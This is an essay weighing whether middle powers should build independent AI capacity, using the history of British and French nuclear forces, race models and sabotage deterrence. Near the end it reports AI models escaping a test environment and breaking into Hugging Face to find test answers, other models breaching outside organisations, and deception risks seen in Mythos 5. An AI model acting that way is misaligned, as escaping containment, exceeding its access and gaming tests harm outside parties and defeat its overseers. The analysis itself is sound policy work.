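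This is the closest AI equivalent so far to a guarantor leaving its allies, and it happened much faster than a nuclear withdrawal could. Britain's Trident force would probably last for months without American cooperation, whereas NATO lost access to Mythos in about a day. The episode is weaker evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce its friends, because American customers lost the models too, the reported reason was a method of bypassing the safety guardrails, and the government began exempting selected partners after two weeks. Still, a British defence minister, Luke Pollard, had reason to tell parliament that relying on a few foreign jurisdictions for advanced AI creates vulnerabilities, as UK Defence Journal reported.

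### Proposals for a third centre

The most ambitious response is to build another centre. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere, pool their computing power, researchers and data to train leading models. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available in the bridge powers, because it includes people from these countries who now work in the United States, and the plan depends on persuading them to return.

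Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the blueprint, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects the pooled capacity to be enough for frontier models, the most capable of their time, within a few years, but thinks keeping up afterwards would probably take far more investment.

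Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) more modestly recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where it matters who is legally in charge. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht is also sceptical of competing to build the best models. He prefers a varied set of deals to import them, with weaker home-grown models in reserve. Some states could commit to one superpower in return for guaranteed access, an option that Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alongside strategies for national AI.

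Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) make the nuclear comparison in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*. They borrow the idea of nuclear latency, the position of a country such as Japan that has no bomb but has the plutonium, industry and experts to make one fairly quickly. They argue that Europe needs "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model in a crisis. They propose agreeing in advance on what counts as a crisis, with an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's promise of mutual defence.

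Their analogy with Japan supports preparing a second centre without building one. But the June blackout lasted eighteen days, which is probably too short for a coalition to agree that a crisis has begun, let alone train a model. For such a case, the more useful part of their plan is to have governments routinely practise switching from one supplier's model to another's.

A US-led alliance to set rules for AI would be the counterpart to McNamara's central control. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed one at a G7 lunch in June 2026, within days of the American order. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of it.

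### Does another developer make a disaster more likely?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version, for AI, of McNamara's charge that small forces are dangerous. It models a race in which *n* teams try to be first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random amount of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

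Two quantities drive the result. A large μ means that skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The teams' enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

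A team has less to lose by being careless when it has more rivals. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount regardless of their number. But the cut harms the team only if it would have won anyway, and the chance of that is 1/*n*.

The same formula gives two reasons to discount this apparently strong support for McNamara. First, each new team adds less risk than the one before. Several American and Chinese companies are already racing, and going from eight teams to nine raises the risk only from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. A single European project that absorbed several national ones could reduce *n*, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Second, enmity matters at least as much as numbers. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams and 33 per cent with three, so three fairly friendly teams are safer than two bitter enemies. But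 the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, which fits badly with a world where Europe is friendly to one leader and wary of the other.

The result changes again if every team's skill is public, because the winner's safety then depends on its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk. A newcomer that comes within 0.3 of the leader raises the risk to 70 per cent, but one that stays in third place does not change it. In this version of the model, a weak European project would add no risk until it moved into second place.

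If each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can even reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, the formula gives a risk of 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. The risk falls because only teams with little skill take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are five teams.

Later models qualify these results further. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds instead that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two other recent models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and others, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.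 In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms facing a shared risk of disaster can go on racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which may be their most important assumption for a middle power. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and a multinational project would start behind. People playing a simplified game are weak evidence about governments, but if trailing projects can also do serious damage, a third-place project adds a risk that the assumption rules out.

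Supporters reply that a public project would not behave like a company. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, argue that democratic states might care more about trustworthiness than about beating a competitor, though they accept that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. The French and British nuclear programmes are a discouraging precedent because both governments justified them partly by prestige.

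### Expensive and soon out of date

McNamara's objection to the cost of independent nuclear forces applies more strongly to an AI centre than it ever did to the British force. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, and it hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for them over several years. France spends less than €7 billion a year on a nuclear force that it considers sufficient.

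The charge of obsolescence is stronger still. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no natural meaning, but they can be used to measure delay. At that rate, a project 7 points behind the leader is about six months late. If the rate continued, a model that matched the leaders when it was finished but never improved would be about 14 points behind a year later, whereas Trident missiles have lasted for decades.

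Epoch AI also estimated that month that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs €1 million today would cost about €77,000 in a year and €6,000 in two. This makes an expensive national model look like a poor investment, but it also makes it cheap to keep a fallback in case access to foreign models is lost. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Brookings concludes that they weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. A government that had an open-weight model on its own computers in June 2026 could have kept using it throughout the blackout.

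### Insurance and bargaining power

The value of that insurance depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans needs only a model that is good enough, and that model works just as well after a better one appears elsewhere. Cyber defence is different, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's older model misses. Downloading last year's model therefore covers most civilian uses fairly well but leaves a country exposed where its security depends on matching an opponent.

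Owning the model also does not remove dependence on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Wolford and colleagues distinguished industrial dependence from operational control in the case of British submarines, and that distinction offers some reassurance here. The United States can refuse to sell more chips but would find it much harder to disable those already installed. However, AI becomes outdated quickly, so an owner who could never buy more chips would fall behind far sooner than a navy without spare parts.

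The argument from bargaining power may be better than the argument from insurance. Centre for British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should become a country whose access to AI serves the interests of Washington and the AI companies. Middle powers already have some means to do this without a frontier model. Europe makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory used in AI systems. Brookings warns against using these as threats, since that would invite the confrontation the strategy is supposed to avoid.

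Washington might well retaliate against a rival project anyway. Brookings says it could attach conditions to chip licences or apply pressure through security ties. Brookings also describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the State Department would tell members of a US-led supply-chain initiative that they cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was aimed at a Chinese organisation and may never be sent, but its wording could also cover a European and Asian partnership.

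The nuclear record offers a mildly hopeful precedent. The United States refused to help France build its nuclear force but secretly helped improve it once it existed. A middle power developing its own AI might likewise find Washington more generous after it had succeeded. But France had de Gaulle's patience, and its weapons did not go out of date within a year, as AI systems can.

### What retaliation would mean

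Insurance and bargaining power correspond to the hedging effect. The complication effect is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on a threat that several governments could each carry out. An ally with its own AI model has no obvious way to "retaliate" with it.

The best-known candidate for such a threat is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out possible steps, which escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies.

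In the retaliation model, an additional government capable of sabotage strengthens deterrence, just as an additional nuclear government does. If a state seeking dominance expects its main rival to have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, an independent bloc with a 10 per cent chance of doing so raises the total to 55 per cent. But the bloc could use cyber units or missiles without having frontier AI of its own, although the best cyberattack tools may increasingly come from frontier models.

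Sabotage is also a mild punishment compared with losing a city. If it only delays a project, a state might accept the risk and start again. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the builder loses 0.25 if it is sabotaged. By the earlier formula, the builder gives up only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 80 per cent. With nuclear retaliation and a loss of 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. Destroying data centres by force would be a harsher punishment than sabotage, but it could also start a war.

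Critics mostly question whether the conditions for the threat can be met. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, points out that progress must pass through a stage that outsiders can detect and stop in time. The main doubt is whether they could detect it, the problem raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A missile test is visible from space, but a better training method may leave no sign outside the laboratory. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with mutual assured destruction more generally.

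Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone called it a strategy, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a fair reply to people who think the alternative to deterrence is a calm race, but it does less to show that the threats would work. Better monitoring would help deterrence, but in some versions of the race model it would also make close rivals take more risks.

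More potential saboteurs would also mean more chances of a mistake, since any one of them could misread an ordinary project as a bid for dominance. This is an instance of the unilateralist's curse. A new AI centre would also be a target. Large data centres sit at known, fixed sites, as Britain's cancelled Blue Streak missile would have, and nobody has an AI equivalent of the missile submarine. Techniques for training one model across several countries might spread the risk, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that the newest ones are untested at the scale of the largest models.

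France aimed its nuclear threat mainly at Moscow, but an American ally that fears being cut off by Washington can also hardly bomb or hack an American data centre and expect to stay in the alliance. At most, its threat of sabotage would add to the West's threat against China.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Proportional deterrence assumes that a small nuclear force can be enough, however large the attacker's arsenal. No level of AI capability is enough in this sense in a military or economic contest, because an advantage depends on what the other side has in any given month. A government therefore cannot spend years settling on an AI model, as Britain could when deciding whether its nuclear force had to threaten Moscow or only ten other cities.

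Small nuclear forces have been sufficient until now, but they might not deter a country with a large lead in AI. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, which could make a disarming strike feasible for the leading country. This is a forecast about technology that nobody has built. If it is right, Britain and France would need access to strong AI to keep their nuclear decisions independent, which is a better reason for a European AI effort than most of the commercial ones.

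AI can also do harm before anyone decides to use it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say poor containment at both companies made the breaches possible.

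The nuclear debate is mostly about who may give an order, but these incidents happened without one. The accident calculation therefore applies to AI better than the retaliation calculation. Each additional developer brings another set of tests and another chance of careless containment, however peaceful its government's intentions. The incidents also partly support the other side, because a country that only buys AI has no say over how the developer tests it.

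AI models also differ from warheads in what a thief would gain. Someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would have the whole capability while the owner still had it too, whereas someone who stole a French warhead would have only that warhead, and France would notice. If each of three centres had a 5 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14 per cent. If a partnership kept the same model in several countries, the model would be only as secure as the weakest site. But copies would also help a small centre, because a finished model can survive the destruction of any single data centre if there are enough chips elsewhere to run it.

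### Racing, checking and withholding

The independent centres discussed so far are competitors, but a state can also act independently by slowing others down. The American directive of 1961 similarly distinguished blocking nuclear use from starting it. In the race model, a state that only blocks does not increase *n*.

A state can make it harder for the AI leaders to expand by withholding supplies they need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. This works slowly because the leaders keep the chips they already have, and it would also hurt the sellers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* goes much further and proposes a coalition that would deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Such a coalition would have to threaten its members' guarantor as well as their adversary, whereas NATO valued the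 British and French forces for adding to the American threat against a common enemy.

A state can also test AI models that others build. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 was the first model in which it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Britain needed access to somebody else's frontier model to find this out, but it did not need its own.

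Checking has become more important because the leading companies now say they want limits. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The employees wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, with safeguards before every increase.

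Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company has put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A company can accept such delays on its own if its nearest rival is months behind, but a limit lasting years would need the agreement of everyone able to break it.

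More racing centres make such an agreement harder. If each party has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them keep to it is 81 per cent with two parties, 73 per cent with three and 53 per cent with six. The number of pairs who have to trust each other rises from one to three to fifteen. Hidden progress makes agreement harder still, as Fudenberg and Koh also found for their two firms. A multinational project that was still below the limit would not be a problem at first, but it would have to join before it caught up. If it had been founded to end dependence on the leaders, its members would probably object to stopping just short of them.

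A centre that can inspect AI development without joining the race may make agreement easier. The United States and China would each have reasons to distrust the other's inspectors, but might accept inspectors from a third party that had no model to promote. Ben Harack, on a University of Oxford page, hopes that middle powers could be "a strong third voice" in a new Cold War. This is more plausible if they act as inspectors than if they enter the race with a small fraction of the chips.

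In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" for building safe AI. The signatories promised outside testing where appropriate, but neither the United States nor China signed. European testers would therefore depend on access that the companies have offered and Washington can withdraw, as it showed in June.
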